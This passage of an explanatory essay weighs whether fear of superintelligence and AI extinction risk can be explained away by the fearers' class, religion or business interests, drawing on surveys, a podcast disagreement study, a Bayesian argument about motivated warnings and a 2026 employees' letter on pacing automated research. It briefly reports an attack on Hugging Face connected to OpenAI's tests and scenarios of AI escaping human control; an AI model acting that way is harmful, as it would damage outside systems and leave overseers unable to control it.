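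Alexander is right that the resemblance doesn't make the danger less real. He doesn't answer Chiang's other argument, that superintelligence is such a vague idea that we could as easily imagine a kindly genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. But Bostrom's argument about resources applies to the mathematician too, since more computing power would help it prove more theorems.

The explanation from capitalism can even support the fear. If competition forces companies to chase profit whatever their managers prefer, it may also force them to release AI before they can control it. People who fear the machine would then be mistaken about the cause of a real danger. Blix and Glimmer's account is close to the ownership view, since they worry about what machines do when somebody owns them for profit.

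### Fear among people at the top

Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society, thinks the fear reflects the comfortable position of the people who hold it. In *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (The New York Times, 2016), she called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from sexism and racism in the algorithms people already use. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices belonged to affluent white men, for whom perhaps the biggest threat was an "artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already faced discrimination had more immediate threats. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the point globally and treats the focus on human extinction as a priority of wealthy people in the global North, though it doesn't recommend ignoring the risk.

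In *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, Kenan Malik (2024) sees a distrust of ordinary people behind the fear. He cites a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic war ends only when an enlightened elite imposes a world government, and its King Egbert remarks that the governed will show their consent by silence. Malik uses the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for insisting that a technology is too dangerous for democratic control. His modern example is OpenAI, whose co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk in an email that it was "totally OK to not share the science". The company later justified its secrecy by saying that bad people could do harm with the technology.

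Malik has identified a real abuse, but the danger a company exploits may still exist. Governments have kept nuclear weapon designs secret, sometimes to hide their own mistakes, and those weapons are dangerous regardless. Malik also relied on the claim that AI was a long way from superintelligence, which was easier to defend in March 2024 than it is now.

Many people who fear AI have asked for more democratic control. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), over 50,000 people signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it is safe. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety called on the leading companies to slow down together (New York State Assembly, 2026). Malik could fairly object that an agreement among companies is not very democratic either,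 even when elected politicians ask for it.

A religious explanation goes back further than any of these. *Big bang, low bar*, a discussion of how the public judges risks, describes a newspaper article whose critics thought the claims about AI "sound closer to a religion than research". In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the same stages in Christian prophecy and in warnings about AI: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when everything is at stake, a rescue and a paradise. She also mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, and concludes that policymakers should give warnings about AI less attention.

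The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust people who announce dates. But any list of such predictions would contain only failures, since nobody would be left to record a success. The stages don't prove much either, because an accurate account of a flood, or of any other serious danger that people might overcome, would have roughly the same plot.

### Who is afraid

The available evidence suggests that ordinary people share the fear but rank it below other worries. If it were mainly an elite concern, surveys should find it mostly among people with high incomes, degrees and jobs in technology.

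Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In the last of their three studies, 4,800 Americans rated AI's existential risks as clearly less likely than immediate ones, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, but thought both would matter about equally if they happened. This supports part of what Crawford says, because the public cares more about present harms than the famous people who fear AI do.

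Machine learning researchers worry about extinction to some degree. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That is a high probability for such an event, but Hoes and Gilardi used a different question in their own study, so the two results don't show whether researchers are more afraid than the public.

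*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of campaign messages on 1,063 people, and the results agreed with the ratings. Talk of extinction had not produced lasting public action, but people became more concerned when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They may still have thought extinction possible. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp.

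The organisers of the 2025 statement on superintelligence reported that 64 percent of people they polled agreed with it and only 5 percent supported the status quo. Campaigners write their own questions, so the true level of agreement may well be lower, but it would have to be much lower for only an elite to hold the fear. The signers included religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. In the study of 20 countries, fear of AI in jobs such as judging was high in both India and the United States, which doesn't suggest that only rich countries are worried, though fear of AI in these jobs is different from fear of extinction.

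All these figures are averages for large groups. They rule out the claim that only an elite is afraid, but an elite could still be more afraid than everyone else. To find out, researchers would have to ask rich and poor people, men and women, and programmers and cleaners the same question about the same danger, and report each group's answers separately.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

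Crawford's charge of distraction is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as someone who thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms would predict. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third study, people who had read the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could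 easily be due to chance.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to use up people's concern. But Crawford was complaining about the "millions of dollars" and the conferences that the subject had attracted, and money and time are more limited than concern. A parliamentary committee that spends its only free week on superintelligence won't hold a hearing on biased hiring software that week, and an experiment with headlines can't measure that effect. Fear of extinction may also have the opposite effect, if it draws in politicians who then work on biased hiring software too.

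### What the two sides disagree about

If the fear were an expression of class or political loyalty, people who argue about AI might turn out to want different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models classified each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. The researchers then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find incompatible premises.

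The figures below are for existential risk. They leave out disagreements that would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic one.

| Type of premise | Share of basic disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks one failure could be final. In arguments about jobs, nearly half of the basic disagreements were only about forecasts, because the speakers couldn't agree on whether new jobs would replace the lost ones, as they have before. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about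 what a real relationship is, but that sample was small.

Podcast guests are an unusual group, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about motives. Interests could also influence people's views without showing up as values. Someone who owns shares in an AI company is unlikely to say he values them above human survival, but he may find it easy to believe an optimistic forecast. The study is still useful because we can check forecasts against what happens without knowing what shares the forecaster owns.

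### When an explanation discredits a belief

A debunking explanation is meant to show that a belief is unjustified by identifying where it came from. Suppose a tenant who hates her landlord believes that the boiler in her flat is dangerous. If she would believe this about any boiler he owned, her belief is not evidence about the boiler. But if she hates him because the last boiler leaked, her hatred and her belief both come from something relevant to whether this one is safe. In either case the boiler may be dangerous, and an engineer can test it without considering how she feels about the landlord.

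So the argument works only if the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and the person has no other good reason for it. Even then, the argument only takes away one reason to accept the belief and doesn't show that it is false.

We can put this in numbers. The odds that a danger is real, after somebody warns of it, are

odds before × (chance of a warning if it is real / chance of a warning if it isn't).

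The table uses invented figures and assumes that we would have put the danger at 10 percent before hearing anyone.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Our estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher with nothing to gain | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| A researcher whose interests decide half the time that she will warn | 80% | 60% | 13% |
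| A lobbyist whose job is to warn | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| An employee who will suffer for speaking | 30% | 5% | 40% |

The lobbyist's warning leaves our estimate of the danger at 10 percent, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that there is no danger. If a motive only partly explains a warning, the warning is weaker evidence but still counts. A warning that harms the speaker's own interests can be stronger evidence than a disinterested one, but only if the risk of harm silences people with weak evidence more than people with strong evidence. That employee's silence would also tell us little, since she usually keeps quiet even when the danger is real.

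People's motives affect how far we should take their word. Motives matter much less when people give an argument that others can check, just as we can accept a proof without trusting the mathematician. But they matter again when the argument is too technical for most of us to follow.

### Scholars, laboratories and investors

Turing thought intellectuals' fear for their position helped explain why they denied that machines could think. Critics now accuse intellectuals of the opposite, exaggerating what machines can do. If wounded pride can lead a professor either to dismiss AI or to expect it to kill everyone, it doesn't explain why he does one rather than the other. Wounded pride would more naturally lead him to complain about the decline of scholarship.

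Companies have clearer motives. A warning that a product may be too powerful to control also advertises the product, and it can lead to rules that keep out competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen said on a podcast in 2023 that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" in which nobody could work on AI without fleets of lawyers (Fortune, 2023).

These motives would produce some warnings even if AI were harmless, so we should give less weight to what companies say about their own models. But some of the evidence now comes from others. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack by itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, so it is hard to see that evidence as advertising for OpenAI.

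People who play down the danger have interests too. Andreessen invests in technology companies, which might earn more under lighter rules. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI had suggested that some safety campaigners were serving themselves or wealthy backers. Both had reasons to say so, since Sacks worked for a government that wants fast growth and Kwon for a company that wants fewer critics. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are about to become extremely rich, which must tempt them to think their work is safe.

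AI executives fear different things. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as worried that a few gatekeepers will control AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as worried that dangerous abilities will spread too fast for anyone to contain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who builds models, Meta gives some of its models away, and Anthropic sells access to models it doesn't release. Each man's fear suits his business. If that discredits one fear, it discredits both, so we have to judge them by the arguments for them.

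### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of a real risk that, once AI systems do the research themselves, AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately setting the pace. According to akrolsmir's copy of the first-day list, the statement had 1,134 signers, including 267 who were anonymous.

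The signers seem to be testifying against their own financial interests. They are paid to make AI better, and many own shares that could lose value if progress slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). The signers also knew things that outsiders didn't, because they worked with unreleased models.

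But signing required fairly little sacrifice. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Restrictions on every company at once would also hurt the leading companies less than stopping alone, and might protect their lead. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that some critics saw established companies trying to shut out rivals, and that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop".

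Sinofsky's point has some force against Amodei, who signed and runs a company, but little against an engineer, who can only stop her own work. Even Amodei could reply that Anthropic's rivals would carry on if it stopped alone. Still, a company that paused at its own expense would be more convincing than one that signed something. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, though by then it had an embarrassing failure to fix.

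Signing was also riskier at some companies than at others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so their employees had less to fear from signing. In *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. A signature from a Google employee may therefore be better evidence than one from an Anthropic employee, since people who worry about AI are also more likely to apply to work at Anthropic.

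About 96 percent of the employees at these companies hadn't signed. Some of them must disagree, but others may never have seen the statement, or may work in subscription sales and have no view on automated research. The 1,134 signers read the same reports and talk to one another, so their signatures aren't fully independent evidence.

The signers also agreed on less than a reader might assume from their number. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a signer at Google, Danny Sawyer, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather see companies design the arrangements voluntarily before the government steps in. The statement doesn't mention extinction, and Nate Soares complained that it was "softpedaling". Mowshowitz thinks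 the vagueness was deliberate and sensible because it let more people sign. But because the statement is vague, the signatures support only the modest claim that AI might develop faster than people can control it and that governments should prepare.

What AI company employees say in private may be better evidence of whether they are afraid than what they or their companies say in public. In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", colleagues wrote in a group chat that he had only said what they had all been saying. The Irish Times learned of the messages from employees, who may have chosen the ones they wanted people to read. But if the fear were only a way to impress investors and regulators, the staff would have had little reason to keep repeating it to one another.
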